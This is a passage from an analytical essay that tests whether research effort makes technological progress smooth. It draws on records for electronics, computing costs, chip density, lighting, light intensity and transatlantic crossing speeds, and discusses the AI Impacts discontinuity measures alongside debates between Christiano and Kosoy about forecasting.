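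Electronics is heavily researched, so these steps are evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that heavy research makes improvement gradual from year to year. But part of the pattern comes from the method, as M'Hamdi and Jeong warn. A running record can only stay flat or rise, so its graph looks like a staircase even if products improve fairly steadily with some noise. When a year has too few products to measure, the next recorded gain can include several years of progress. The researchers also haven't confirmed that the catalogue dates match when products first went on sale.

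They add that a claim about punctuated progress should be compared with what chance would produce. In a larger panel of 204 capabilities, 270 of 2,449 yearly observations were advances, or 11%. If advances came at random at that rate, 89% of episodes would last a single year, because the following year would usually have no advance. If the advances were also equal in size, the first would supply about 89% of the three-year gain. Under perfectly steady progress, the first year would supply 33%. The actual results, 77.8% and 79.3%, are close to what rare, independent advances would produce, with slightly more clustering. The comparison is rough because the 29 hand-picked capabilities may have had advances more often than the larger panel did.

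The study has some data on competition, which matters because rival firms are supposed to release intermediate products. M'Hamdi and Jeong first forecast advances in the 204 capabilities from each capability's own history. They then added 20 indicators, including the effective number of manufacturers among the top 10% of products (calculated like $n_{\text{eff}}$), and the forecasts got worse. The chance that the model would rank a year with an advance above a year without one fell by about 4 percentage points on average, and fell in 15 of the 19 years tested.

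This is weak evidence on whether competition smooths progress. The researchers added the competition indicators only in combination with the others, so the extra variables may have obscured the effect of a useful one. They also forecast when an advance would happen, not how large it would be. And a count of manufacturers in a catalogue isn't a count of research teams, since two firms may sell chips based on the same process.

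### Would these steps count as discontinuities?

M'Hamdi and Jeong don't apply AI Impacts' ten-year rule. Whether a step would meet it depends on the earlier trend. If the last record was a year old, the step must equal 11 years of progress, because the rule subtracts the year that passed:

| Earlier improvement per year | Smallest step that counts |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.24-fold |
| 5% | 1.7-fold |
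| 10% | 2.9-fold |
| 20% | 7.4-fold |
| 30% | 18-fold |

A step that only just passes the 1.26-fold threshold would count as a discontinuity only if the capability had been improving by about 2% a year or less. Even a 2.5-fold step would count only if the capability had been improving by less than about 9% a year. Some of the steps in slow-moving capabilities probably are discontinuities, but a 1.26-fold advance in a fast-moving capability is much too small to be one.

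Steps that follow a long pause are even less likely to count, because an advance that only catches up with the trend scores zero.

Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, write that no known results demonstrate statistically reliable discontinuities in performance. Earlier scholars had reported dramatic improvements in industries such as cement, glass, airlines and microcomputers. Park and Magee suggest that missing data could explain such cases when a technology improves quickly. For example, a technology that improves by 50% a year will be 7.6 times better after five years, and a historian who has only the first and last figures may mistake this for a sudden jump.

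That warning is sensible, but it comes from a review of earlier work, particularly a study by Magee and colleagues, rather than from new tests of performance data. It is too strong as a statement about all technologies, because missing data can't explain the leap in explosive power in 1945.

Park and Magee did test a way of finding breakthroughs in knowledge. They simulated networks of up to 30,000 patents citing each other, planted an artificial breakthrough in each, and tried five ways of detecting it. The best ranked the planted patent among the top three at least 96% of the time. It also gave high ranks to three real patents behind a well-known breakthrough in magnetic storage, a sensor that reads data from disks. Hard disks are among the steadier technologies in the cost data, relative to how fast they improved. So a field can have a radical new idea without an obvious break in its costs,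 perhaps because engineers need years to turn the idea into better products.

### Stepped over a year, smooth over a decade

Much of the disagreement between these studies disappears once the time scale is clear. In the random-walk model, the typical scatter grows only with the square root of time, so relative to average progress over $\tau$ years it is

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\tau}}{\mu\tau} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu\sqrt{\tau}}$$

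For solar modules, the size of the fluctuations relative to the average trend falls from 126% over one year to 40% over ten. Good and bad years tend to cluster, which makes the decline slower. With the amount of clustering that best fits Farmer and Lafond's forecasts, the ten-year figure would be about 54%. Either way, the same price history looks erratic in yearly data and much more regular by the decade, with no change in research effort.

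Steps average out in a similar way if they are frequent enough. A processor that doubles in speed every second year has made no progress at all in half of the years, but over any decade it improves exactly 32-fold. If steps come at random, with a probability $p$ each year, and are all the same size, the relative scatter over $\tau$ years is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p\tau}}$$

If a step occurs every other year on average, the standard deviation of the number of steps is 100% of the mean for a single year and 32% for a decade. At the 11% annual rate in M'Hamdi and Jeong's larger panel, it is still about 90% for a decade, and nearly a third of decades would contain no step. (This leaves out gains below the threshold, which would make progress somewhat smoother.) A single specification of a single component can therefore improve unevenly even over ten years.

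A finished product combines many components, and their steps don't all come in the same year. If 30 components contributed equally to a computer's performance and advanced independently, the computer's relative scatter would be about 52% over one year and 16% over ten. The averaging argument therefore applies to parts as well as research teams, so a broad metric will look smoother than a narrow one even when the research effort is the same.

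A fair comparison therefore has to use the same time interval and equally broad metrics for every technology. Ten-yearly records of ship size, for instance, would look about three times as smooth as yearly records of the same ships. Another measure of smoothness is how long average progress takes to match the typical scatter, which is $(\sigma/\mu)^2$ years in the random-walk model. This is about three months for transistors, a year and a half for solar modules and 13 years for aluminium. If the claim is right, the time should be shorter for heavily researched technologies. Transistors fit this pattern, but the time for geothermal electricity is even shorter, at about ten weeks.

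## Follow transistors and lighting as effort grew

Transistors and aluminium differ in much more than research effort, so their records are hard to compare. An alternative is to follow a single field for a long time and see whether its progress became smoother as effort rose. Computing and artificial lighting both have records that start well before 1900, and the basic task in each has stayed roughly the same.

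### New devices started out worse

The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, glass bulbs in which a current flows between electrodes. In 1947, researchers at Bell Labs built the first transistor, which does the same job in a small piece of solid material. The MOSFET, or MOS transistor, followed around 1960. It controls the current through a piece of silicon by applying a voltage across a thin insulating layer. The Computer History Museum's *13 Sextillion & Counting* credits the MOSFET with combining small size, low cost and low energy use, and nearly all modern chips use it. Each new device was worse than the old one in some important way.

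| New device | Old device | Early weakness | When it caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor, 1947 | Vacuum tube | Couldn't handle much power | Replaced tubes in computers around 1959–61 |
| Silicon transistor, 1954 | Germanium transistor | Too slow for many computers | July 1961 |
| MOS transistor, about 1960 | Bipolar transistor | Slower, and unstable | Gradually, starting with memory |

According to Asymco's blog post *The parable of the transistor* (2010), most designers in the late 1940s and early 1950s considered the transistor inferior to the tube because it couldn't supply the power that popular consumer products needed. Silicon transistors coped with heat better than germanium ones but were slower. Computer History Museum's *1961* describes how they caught up after the computer company Cray worked for gave Fairchild Semiconductor a $500,000 contract to develop a faster one, a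 clear case of directed effort.

Unstable electrical behaviour delayed the first MOS chips, and MOS transistors were generally slower than the bipolar transistors already in use, according to Computer History Museum's *Tortoise of Transistors Wins the Race*. IBM used them in computer memory, where cost mattered more than speed. For almost twenty years, memory was where IBM adopted them most readily, according to Electrochemical Society (2007). By September 1969, a new design with silicon gates had made MOS transistors faster and compatible with bipolar chips, the trade magazine Electronics reported in *A faster generation of MOS devices with low thresholds* (1969).

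A device that starts behind but improves faster doesn't make the record jump when it takes over. Suppose a new switch has a hundredth of the old one's performance, and its performance doubles every two years while the old one's stays flat. The new switch catches up after about 13 years, and from then on the record doubles every two years (Christiano makes a similar argument about crossing curves).

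In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) found that the first version of an important technology usually has little practical value, and that improvement then speeds up. For example, the first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save its first patient. Korzekwa suggests that the easiest way to make something work at all is to ignore most practical requirements. Theodore Maiman, for instance, built the first laser while rivals were attempting more useful designs that were much harder to get right.

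Korzekwa didn't test these patterns rigorously, and gave about a 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong. Most of the examples were also technologies that people had suggested as possible jumps. If the first pattern holds, it weakens the case that effort explains smooth progress, because practical metrics would then seldom jump in any field, however many people were working on it.

The transistor is also an awkward example of a neglected technology. According to History of Computer Communications, the government funded research on several possible replacements for the vacuum tube. Several approaches were therefore competing before the transistor won, and the averaging argument predicts smooth progress under those conditions.

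### The cost of computing changed pace more than it jumped

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) provides the broadest long record, covering 253 devices from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus measured how fast each machine could do standard tasks and divided its cost by that speed. The tasks changed from simple addition to modern benchmark programs, so the early and late figures are only roughly comparable. The table converts Nordhaus's estimates into ordinary percentages.

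| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing | Main technology |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | Mechanical and electromechanical calculators |
| 1945–55 | 36% | Vacuum tubes |
| 1955–65 | 35% | Tubes, then transistors |
| 1965–75 | 30% | Transistors, then integrated circuits |
| 1975–85 | 19% | Microprocessors |
| 1985–95 | 52% | Microprocessors |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | Microprocessors |

The largest change in rate came around 1944, with a second clear one around 1985. The arrival of transistors barely shows. But Nordhaus's regression joins its line segments end to end, so it can detect a change in slope but not a sudden step. Its estimate for 1955 is also so imprecise that the rate could have changed by nearly half without showing up clearly.

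Nordhaus's median computing costs for each decade are a rough check on whether transistors caused a sudden drop. The median fell about 34-fold between the 1940s and the 1950s, and about 23-fold between the 1950s and the 1960s, when transistors took over. (The published table gives the 1950s median as $76 per million units of computing power, but it should be about $0.76 to match the growth rates calculated from the table.) A large extra drop caused by transistors therefore seems unlikely, although a smaller one might not show up in medians for whole decades.

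Computing speed improved far more than cost in the 1940s. ENIAC, the American electronic computer announced in 1946, was about a thousand times as fast as machines built from mechanical relays. In Nordhaus's data, median speed rose 94-fold between 1900–39 and the 1940s, but the median cost of a given amount of computing fell only 3.6-fold because the new machines were extremely expensive.

Even that fall would probably count as a discontinuity under the AI Impacts rule. Costs had been falling by about 1% a year, so a 3.6-fold fall equaled roughly 115 years of progress at that rate, or about 90 after subtracting the time that had passed. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for about 44% of the improvement from hand calculation to the 1940s, but only about 4% of the improvement from hand calculation to 2006. This somewhat supports the share version of the claim, since the field grew enormously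 after the war and most of its later progress came without a comparable step.

It is harder to say how neglected computing was before the war. Manufacturers had made about 910,000 calculating machines by 1920, so total effort was considerable. But nearly all commercial machines before the war only did addition, and their buyers mainly wanted quicker and more accurate bookkeeping, so probably little effort went into fast general computation. Military demand then surged during the war, so we can't tell from the 1940s whether neglect or a sudden rise in effort was responsible.

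The change around 1985 is a problem for the idea that effort makes the pace itself steady. Computing was by then a large and heavily researched industry, yet costs went from falling 19% a year to falling 52% a year. A change in the mix of machines may explain part of this. Median memory in Nordhaus's sample halved between the 1970s and 1980s, which suggests that the sample included more small personal computers and fewer large machines. Nordhaus couldn't explain the slowdown before 1980 either.

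Energy use had a more visible step. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, calculated how many computations computers could do per kilowatt-hour. In 1959–61, when tube and transistor machines were on sale together, the most efficient computers did about a hundred times as many per kilowatt-hour as the least efficient. Efficiency rose faster than usual during the change from tubes to transistors, then more slowly while computers used separate transistors.

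On a slide from a talk the year before, Koomey (2010) called the changeover a "big jump", just below a figure showing that a smooth exponential explained 98% of the variation since 1946. These can both be true because efficiency doubled every 1.57 years for 63 years, a rise of about a trillionfold, so a hundredfold jump takes up only a sixth of the height of a logarithmic graph. Efficiency had also been doubling every 1.35 years in the tube era, so even a hundredfold jump equals only about nine years of progress at that rate, just short of the ten-year threshold.

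Designers of tube computers cared about power consumption mainly because heat made the tubes unreliable. The larger step was therefore in power consumption, which they improved mostly for the sake of reliability. This fits the claim if "effort" means effort aimed at the metric itself, but two metrics from one changeover are very little evidence.

### Each method levels off, but density keeps rising

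Chip density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, rose unevenly during the years when research grew most. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) tracked the densest chip made by Fairchild or Intel in each year from 1959 to 2013 and found six waves of growth. Density typically rose about tenfold in six years and then hardly changed for at least three.

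They link the waves to changes in manufacturing. The early ones include photolithography (printing circuits with light), MOS transistors and silicon gates. In the 1990s, manufacturers adopted deep-ultraviolet lithography, whose shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Each method has a limit, so progress with it follows an S-curve, and the total is a sum of such curves:

$$T(t) = \sum_i \frac{K_i}{1+e^{-r_i(t-\tau_i)}}$$

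Here $T$ is density, $K_i$ is the extra density that method $i$ eventually adds, $r_i$ is how quickly it develops and $\tau_i$ is the year in which it is halfway there. If each method has a ceiling $R$ times as high as the last and a new one arrives every $L$ years, density grows at an average rate of

$$\frac{\ln R}{L}$$

even though every individual method stops improving. Tenfold waves nine years apart give a doubling every 32 or 33 months. Burg and Ausubel's simple exponential for the years since 1973 has a doubling time of 33 months. *The real cost of sequencing* also describes Moore's law as many overlapping S-curves.

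More effort could make the total smoother by having the next method ready before the current one runs out. It could also produce many small methods instead of a few large ones. If it did either, the later waves should be smaller or closer together. The table gives the rise from one ceiling to the next, calculated from Burg and Ausubel's estimates. (It puts the last ceiling at 6.95 on their logarithmic scale, because the published figure of 9.95 lies outside its own error range.)

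| Midpoint of the wave | Years since the previous midpoint | Rise in density |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 6 | 19-fold |
| 1980 | 8 | 8-fold |
| 1991 | 11 | 11-fold |
| 1999 | 8 | 22-fold |
| 2008 | 9 | 13-fold |

The waves did not get smaller or more frequent, even though the industry's research effort grew 18-fold. This is fairly direct evidence against the size version of the claim, because much of the research was meant to improve something close to density.

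It isn't strong evidence, though. The data include only one chip per year, and nearly all of the later chips came from Intel, so a rival's advances can't fill in Intel's flat years. The averaging argument is about a whole field and could still be right. Burg and Ausubel's procedure was also likely to find plateaus, because it searched for rapid growth followed by at least four nearly flat years and favoured flat stretches. Their six-wave curve fit better than a plain exponential, even after a penalty for its extra complexity, but random variation in yearly records can produce a similar result.

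### Chips up to 2026

Transistors have shrunk more slowly since about 2000. Efficiency gains slowed at around the same time, according to a 2015 article by Koomey and Naffziger quoted in AI Impacts' *Electrical efficiency of computing*. The industry has still kept introducing new manufacturing methods. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started mass-producing its "2-nanometre" chips in the last quarter of 2025. It planned to start increasing output of these chips at five factories in 2026, its fastest expansion so far, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026).

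Cost per transistor has improved less than density. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that it stayed almost flat between leading generations for years and is now rising with TSMC's newest processes. The reason, Hutcheson (2025) explains in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, is that the cost of processing each square centimetre of silicon is growing faster than the number of transistors that fit on it. Both are industry analysts, and their figures are estimates rather than published company accounts.

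*Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026), a review of a chip conference, reports that massive research efforts now yield small gains. One possible next method is to stack transistors. TSMC has used it to make experimental memory cells about 30% smaller than comparable ones, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution*. That is about 1.4 times the density for one type of component, compared with roughly tenfold for a whole wave in the past.

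Recent chip progress is therefore smooth partly because it is slower. This fits the size version of the claim, but a field near its physical or economic limits would improve in small steps however much anyone spent on it. The chip record can't separate the two explanations, because effort rose as the easy improvements ran out.

### Lamps and the price of light

Lighting is a useful comparison because people tried hard to improve some of its qualities and largely ignored others. Households and businesses have always wanted cheap light, and companies have competed to supply it since the gasworks of the early nineteenth century.

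In rounded textbook figures, a tallow candle gives a little under 0.1 lumens of light per watt from its burning fuel. Edison's early electric bulbs gave 2 to 3 lumens per watt of electricity, and tungsten bulbs reached about 12 by the 1920s. Ordinary household bulbs then improved very little for the rest of the century. Compact fluorescent lamps give around 60 lumens per watt, and good LEDs give more than 100.

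Edison's bulb improved the efficiency of the lamp much more than the efficiency of the whole system. The gain was more than twentyfold if the power station is left out, but early stations turned less than a tenth of the energy in their coal into electricity, so the bulb gave less than 0.3 lumens per watt of coal. The bulb also competed with gas lamps, which soon improved greatly with the invention of the gas mantle, a mesh that glows brightly in a flame.

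LEDs followed the same path as transistors. The first visible-light LEDs, in 1962, were about as efficient as a candle and gave only a dim red light. Manufacturers used them as indicator lamps on equipment, and white LEDs didn't overtake ordinary bulbs until almost four decades later. Anyone tracking LED efficiency could have seen them catching up.

The broadest metric is the price of light, which includes the cost of fuel and is close to the main purpose of lighting. In a 1996 study, Nordhaus estimated that the work needed to buy a given amount of light fell by a factor of tens of thousands between 1800 and the early 1990s. Some of the apparent leaps in lamps look smaller once we count the whole cost. This mildly supports the size version. It can't test the frequency version, because the price series has only about one observation per decade and there is no matching series for research effort.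 The long plateau in household bulbs shows that commercial competition doesn't guarantee steady improvement in a particular product.

### The brightest light

A different metric, the greatest intensity of any artificial light, grew very unevenly. Intensity is the power that falls on a given area. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* starts with the burning glass of ancient Greece, which focused sunlight to light fires. The next sources on its list are burning magnesium, from 1808, and a mercury arc lamp, from 1936. On average, the record grew by only about 0.4% a year.

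In 1943 scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, needed a bright flash to photograph very fast explosions. They surrounded a high explosive with argon gas, and the shock wave heated the gas to about 25,000 kelvin, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 for earlier explosives, arc lamps and flash tubes. AI Impacts measured a discontinuity equal to about 1,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Because that rate was so slow, the jump corresponds to a flash something like fifty times as intense as the 1936 lamp.

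Grace judged that this discontinuity wasn't robust. There are very few data points before 1943, and AI Impacts hadn't studied the development of arc lamps closely. The change in growth rate is much clearer, since intensity increased by an average of 90% a year over the next 65 years, mostly because of lasers. (The AI Impacts page gives 190%, but that would multiply intensity by about $10^{30}$, while the best lasers are only about $10^{16}$ times as intense as an argon flash.)

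AI Impacts also asked how much effort had gone into increasing peak intensity, and concluded that there had been little interest in it. Photographers wanted flashes that were short, safe and convenient, and the American military wanted to light up aircraft and targets. Even the argon flash was designed to give off a lot of light in total rather than to concentrate it on a small spot. Charles Townes, one of the laser's inventors, thought someone could have built a laser by about 1930, when physicists already understood the principles. AI Impacts concluded that a lack of interest had held back both inventions more than a lack of knowledge.

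This is one of the better historical cases for the claim, because the metric was neglected although the field around it was not, and the researchers looked into effort specifically. But demand for bright light wasn't negligible by the time the laser arrived. Two years earlier, *High-Intensity Pulsed Light Sources* (Vanyukov and Mak, 1958) listed high-speed photography, optical location and the study of chemical reactions among the uses for such sources. The argon flash also came out of a huge wartime programme, so it might be a result of sudden demand as much as of earlier neglect.

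Work on lasers increased quickly after 1960, and AI Impacts found no further discontinuities in intensity. This is weak evidence that effort made progress smoother, because a metric growing by 90% a year would have to grow about 1,200-fold in a single year to count as a discontinuity. The laser also attracted much of that effort because it already worked and had so much room to improve, so the fast growth that followed may be due as much to the invention as to the number of people working on it.

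## Compare aircraft speed records with Atlantic crossing times

Four of the ten large robust events in Grace's survey set speed records for crossing the Atlantic: two telegraph cables, an aircraft and a missile. These jumps happened even though many people were trying to cross quickly, whereas few were trying to make the brightest possible light when that record jumped. Each of the four Atlantic technologies replaced an older way of crossing, so the route is a good test of the part of the claim about repurposed technologies. Aircraft are especially useful because they appear in records both for top speed anywhere and for speed across the Atlantic.

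### A jump of 19 years and a jump of 351

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers official records from 1903 to 1976. The series starts at 6.8 mph, the ground speed of the Wright brothers' first flight. It had about 60 entries by March 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, raised the record from 822 to 1,132 mph. The record had been rising by

$$r = \frac{822.1 - 6.8}{1955.64 - 1903.96} \approx 15.8 \text{ mph a year}$$

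and about half a year had passed since the last one, so the jump was

$$J = \frac{1132 - 822.1}{15.8} - 0.55 \approx 19 \text{ years}$$

This is the only discontinuity in the series, and it isn't very impressive. On an exponential trend, it shrinks to about three years of progress. The series also covers only aircraft that can take off under their own power, and an American rocket plane dropped from a bomber had already passed 1,600 mph in 1953. The change in the rate of progress was more important. Records rose by an average of 129 mph a year from 1956 to 1965, and at that rate the Fairey's gain would have taken less than two and a half years.

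The Atlantic record looks very different. For the years 1841 to 1909, AI Impacts used the winners of the Blue Riband, whose average speed rose from 10.98 to 26.06 knots. Then in June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified bomber, at an average of 106 knots. The same calculation gives

$$r = \frac{26.06 - 10.98}{1909.75 - 1841.62} \approx 0.2213 \text{ knots a year}$$

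$$J = \frac{106 - 26.06}{0.2213} - 9.7 \approx 351 \text{ years}$$

An exponential trend reduces this to about 100 years, which is still large.

However, the flight did not require a leap in aircraft speed. Alcock and Brown averaged about 122 mph, slower than the airspeed record of about 127 mph that a French racing plane had set in 1913. Their gain of about 92 mph over the fastest liner equals more than three centuries of progress for ships, but less than six years at the average pace of airspeed records.

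### How a lack of range stored up the gains in speed

Grace attributes the jump to a threshold in range. The Wright Flyer's top speed in 1903 was about 30 mph, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ship trend, and probably not ahead at all if we compared its top speed with the ships' top speeds. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles.

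Aircraft then improved in both speed and range. Each gain in speed raised the airspeed record but didn't affect the Atlantic record, because no aircraft could cross without stopping. When an aircraft first had enough range to cross nonstop, the Atlantic record improved in one day as a result of more than a decade of speed gains.

A simple model shows how the delay determines the size of the jump. Suppose that aircraft gain $a$ knots a year and ships gain $s$, and that aircraft match the speed of ships $w$ years before they can cross. The jump, in years of progress by ships, is then

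$$J = \frac{(a-s)w}{s} = \left(\frac{a}{s}-1\right)w$$

If aircraft matched the liners in late 1909 and reached 106 knots by mid-1919, they gained about 8.2 knots a year, compared with 0.22 for ships. Each year before aircraft could cross the Atlantic therefore added about 36 years to the jump. On the same trend, if aircraft had been able to cross in mid-1914, the jump would have been about 170 years.

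A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's non-stop flight, another crew managed a slightly worse version, crossing the Atlantic by air in several hops. The longest hop covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but the whole journey took more than ten days, about twice as long as a fast liner needed. The flight was progress towards a non-stop crossing, but it does not appear in the record of fastest crossings because ships were already faster.

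Passing a threshold produces a jump only if the new technology is already much faster than the old one. Steamships, like aircraft, had to carry enough fuel for the whole crossing, but the first one to manage it was slower than a fast sailing ship, so it produced no jump.

### The telegraph was already fast on land

In May 1844 Samuel Morse sent a telegraph message from Washington to Baltimore, forty miles away, according to American Heritage's *What Hath God Wrought?* (2025). The telegraph already sent short messages far faster than any ship, but it couldn't carry news to Europe until someone laid a working cable about 2,000 miles long.

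The first transatlantic telegraph cable began carrying messages in August 1858, but it was very slow and failed within weeks. Queen Victoria's 98-word message took 16 hours to send and President Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). Even so, the cable raised the average speed of a 140-character message from 14 to 455 knots, which AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* counts as a jump of more than 2,000 years of progress at the previous rate.

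The size of this jump depends on the length of the message. A steamship took about nine days, so Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words at the speed of the Queen's message, or about 3,200 words at the speed of Buchanan's reply. The jump was therefore enormous for a merchant who wanted one price, but a newspaper editor who wanted a long report would not have received it any sooner.

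Whether a jump appears also depends on the route. AI Impacts expected a jump to be more likely because the metric excluded methods that worked only on land or over short distances. *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (AI Impacts, 2020) found no discontinuity in the broader measure of bandwidth multiplied by distance.

The 1866 cable, which lasted, was about 78 times as fast as the 1858 one. This was a jump of about 1,330 years of progress on a linear trend from 1841 to 1858, but only about 12 years on an exponential trend, because the 1858 cable had already made that trend so steep.

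### A missile can't cross the ocean slowly

An aircraft can have a long range and a low speed, but a ballistic missile can't. It is unpowered for most of its flight, so its range depends on how fast it is going when its engines stop. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed $v$ has a range of $R = v^2/g$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal speed is then

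$$\frac{v}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}}$$

For 1,600 miles, this is about 6,900 knots. The fastest earlier crossing in AI Impacts' military series was by an airliner, at 288 knots in 1945, and the record had been rising by about 18 knots a year. Any ballistic missile that could cross the Atlantic in 1957 therefore had to be at least 350 years or so ahead of the linear trend.

The Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, flew in August 1957. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates its speed at about 10,000 knots and the jump at about 500 years. The jump would have been below 100 years only if the missile had travelled at less than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 km. The series probably misses some records, since by the early 1950s jet bombers had crossed the Atlantic faster than the 1945 airliner.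 But even a 500-knot crossing in 1955 would leave a jump of more than 400 years.

The exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight, as the following table shows. The exponential figures come from the same data as the linear ones.

| Event | Old record | New record | Jump, linear trend | Jump, exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable, 1858 | 14 knots | 455 knots | 2,083 years | about 200 years |
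| Cable, 1866 | 455 knots | 35,381 knots | 1,329 years | about 12 years |
| Non-stop flight, 1919 | 26 knots | 106 knots | 351 years | about 100 years |
| Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 822 mph | 1,132 mph | 19 years | about 3 years |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | 288 knots | about 10,000 knots | 524 years | about 28 years |

The Atlantic jumps are still larger than the Fairey's if we ignore the trends and compare each new record with the old one. The smallest Atlantic jump was fourfold, while the Fairey's was less than 1.4-fold.

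### What an observer could have forecast

Someone tracking only ships would have expected a record of about 28 knots in 1919. In each case, though, people following the newer technology had years of warning.

- **Telegraph.** Morse's line opened 14 years before the Atlantic cable, and a cable had been working under the English Channel since 1851. An observer could have known that messages would cross in hours or less once a cable was long enough and the signal survived the distance.
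- **Aircraft.** The Wrights flew 24 miles in 1905, so range had to double about six more times to reach 1,600 miles. One doubling every two years would have pointed to 1917. By 1913 the fastest aircraft flew at four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the rough size of the jump was also foreseeable.
- **Missiles.** Germany's V-2 rocket had a range of about 320 km in 1944. By the formula above, its horizontal speed was about 2,400 knots, eight times the speed of the 1945 airliner. Crossing the Atlantic required about eight times the range and therefore about 2.8 times the speed.

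People anticipated the flight. According to Skift's *The Battle for the Future of Airlines Is Still Being Fought Over* (2017), the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, decided in 1913 to promote a transatlantic flight. It offered a large cash prize, which it suspended during the war. In 1919, several teams were preparing to compete for it.

The dates of the improvements were harder to forecast than their sizes. Cyrus Field, the American businessman behind the Atlantic cable, made five attempts between 1857 and 1866, so a forecaster who expected the first to produce a lasting connection would have been nine years off. Many people also doubted the Wrights' claims until their public flights of 1908, according to *Blaming Wilbur and Orville* (2015), and so missed nearly five of the sixteen years of warning.

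### Do the two curves cross in public?

These cases bear on Christiano's argument, made after the 2021 debate, that a new approach usually starts out worse than the existing one. In a small field, people may not notice the new approach until it takes the lead, but in a big field they start investing in it well before then, often spending a significant fraction of what they spend on the old one. Observers can therefore see both approaches improving continuously and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. Transistors followed this pattern.

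Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that progress comes partly from small improvements and partly from qualitatively new ideas. A new idea may not make performance jump immediately, because turning it into a product takes work, but it changes the rate of progress, so nobody can safely extrapolate a trend past the next new idea. Kosoy accepted that progress might be predictable over a year, but thought a new technology could easily upset a forecast for the next decade. Kosoy also objected that Christiano's claim depends on how we draw the boundary of a field, and that someone can redraw it after the fact.

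Each side is right about part of the Atlantic record. Aircraft, telegraphs and rockets all improved for more than ten years, and were noticed by investors or governments, before they took over the route. This supports Christiano's view that there is warning beforehand. But each new technology became faster than the old one long before it could cross the Atlantic. By the time it could, it was far ahead, so the record jumped. Continuous progress in both technologies gives a continuous record only if the new one can compete as soon as it matches the old one's speed.

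Christiano allowed for exceptions in which a technology is necessarily much better than its predecessors once it is possible at all. Christiano's example was a project with a huge fixed cost that nobody can reduce by accepting higher running costs. An ocean cable comes close, because it can't carry messages until it is complete. Christiano thought such exceptions were uncommon, and they may be rare among all technologies, but they account for four of the ten largest jumps in Grace's survey. Powered flight may have been another. In a discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed out that the Wrights had no earlier prototypes that flew but were 80% slower.

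Kosoy's warning about extrapolation also holds up. A forecaster in 1840 who used the speed of ships to predict how fast a short message would cross in 1870 would have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000, and telegraphy was too new to have a trend that could correct the forecast. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, a post about a similar disagreement over AI, asks whether most improvement comes from existing systems following their curves or from new systems on steeper ones. On the Atlantic, it mostly came from new systems. Airspeed records rose about 60 times as fast as liner speeds, in knots per year.

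### How much effort went into each technology?

Shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband for decades and aimed much of their effort directly at crossing speed. Their record rose smoothly, with one discontinuity in 68 years. It was a gain of only 8%, by the steamship *Oregon* in 1884, and barely reached the ten-year threshold. The record for ships fits the claim, but the companies' sustained effort didn't prevent a jump in crossing speed when aircraft arrived.

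Much more effort had gone into aviation by 1919 than by 1903. Bowen and Rodrigue, two transport geographers, say the First World War strongly spurred aircraft development. The war left surplus planes and thousands of unemployed pilots, which made it easier to convert a bomber for an ocean crossing. Missiles later received even more effort. In the 1950s, the United States relied on nuclear weapons, carried by bombers and missiles, to offset the Soviet bloc's larger armies, and the Soviet government was also spending heavily on missiles.

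The ocean cable is the best candidate for a neglected technology. Land telegraphy was a growing industry, but Field led all five attempts to lay a cable across the Atlantic and put in a good deal of his own money. After the 1858 cable failed, the public lost confidence, and it took until 1864 to raise enough capital to try again. If several rival companies had kept laying cables during those years, some of the cables would probably have been better than the 1858 one and worse than the 1866 one. Neglect may therefore have made the second jump larger. It explains the first jump less well, because even a barely working cable was 32 times as fast as a ship.

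The field-boundary objection matters here. If the metric is crossing speed, the effort should include work on liners as well as aircraft, and on that basis the 1919 flight counts against the frequency and size versions of the claim. It also weakens the share version, because on a logarithmic scale it supplied about 28% of the progress in passenger crossing speed between 1841 and 1974. A defender of the claim could count the jump as support by defining the field as "flying the Atlantic non-stop", which only a few teams were attempting, rather than as "crossing the Atlantic" or "aviation", both of which were crowded by the end of the war.

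The records after 1919 fit the claim better. Aircraft made about eight record crossings between 1919 and 1974, and four of those after the first were discontinuities of 19 to 25 years. Official airspeed records had only one discontinuity between 1903 and 1976, although the same industry built the aircraft. AI Impacts suggests that people paid less attention to Atlantic speed in the age of flight than in the Blue Riband years, and considers this weak support for the idea that neglected metrics jump more. Its evidence of inattention is that the fastest subsonic airliner crossing, in 1979, used a plane built in 1965 and seems to have been more or less unplanned.

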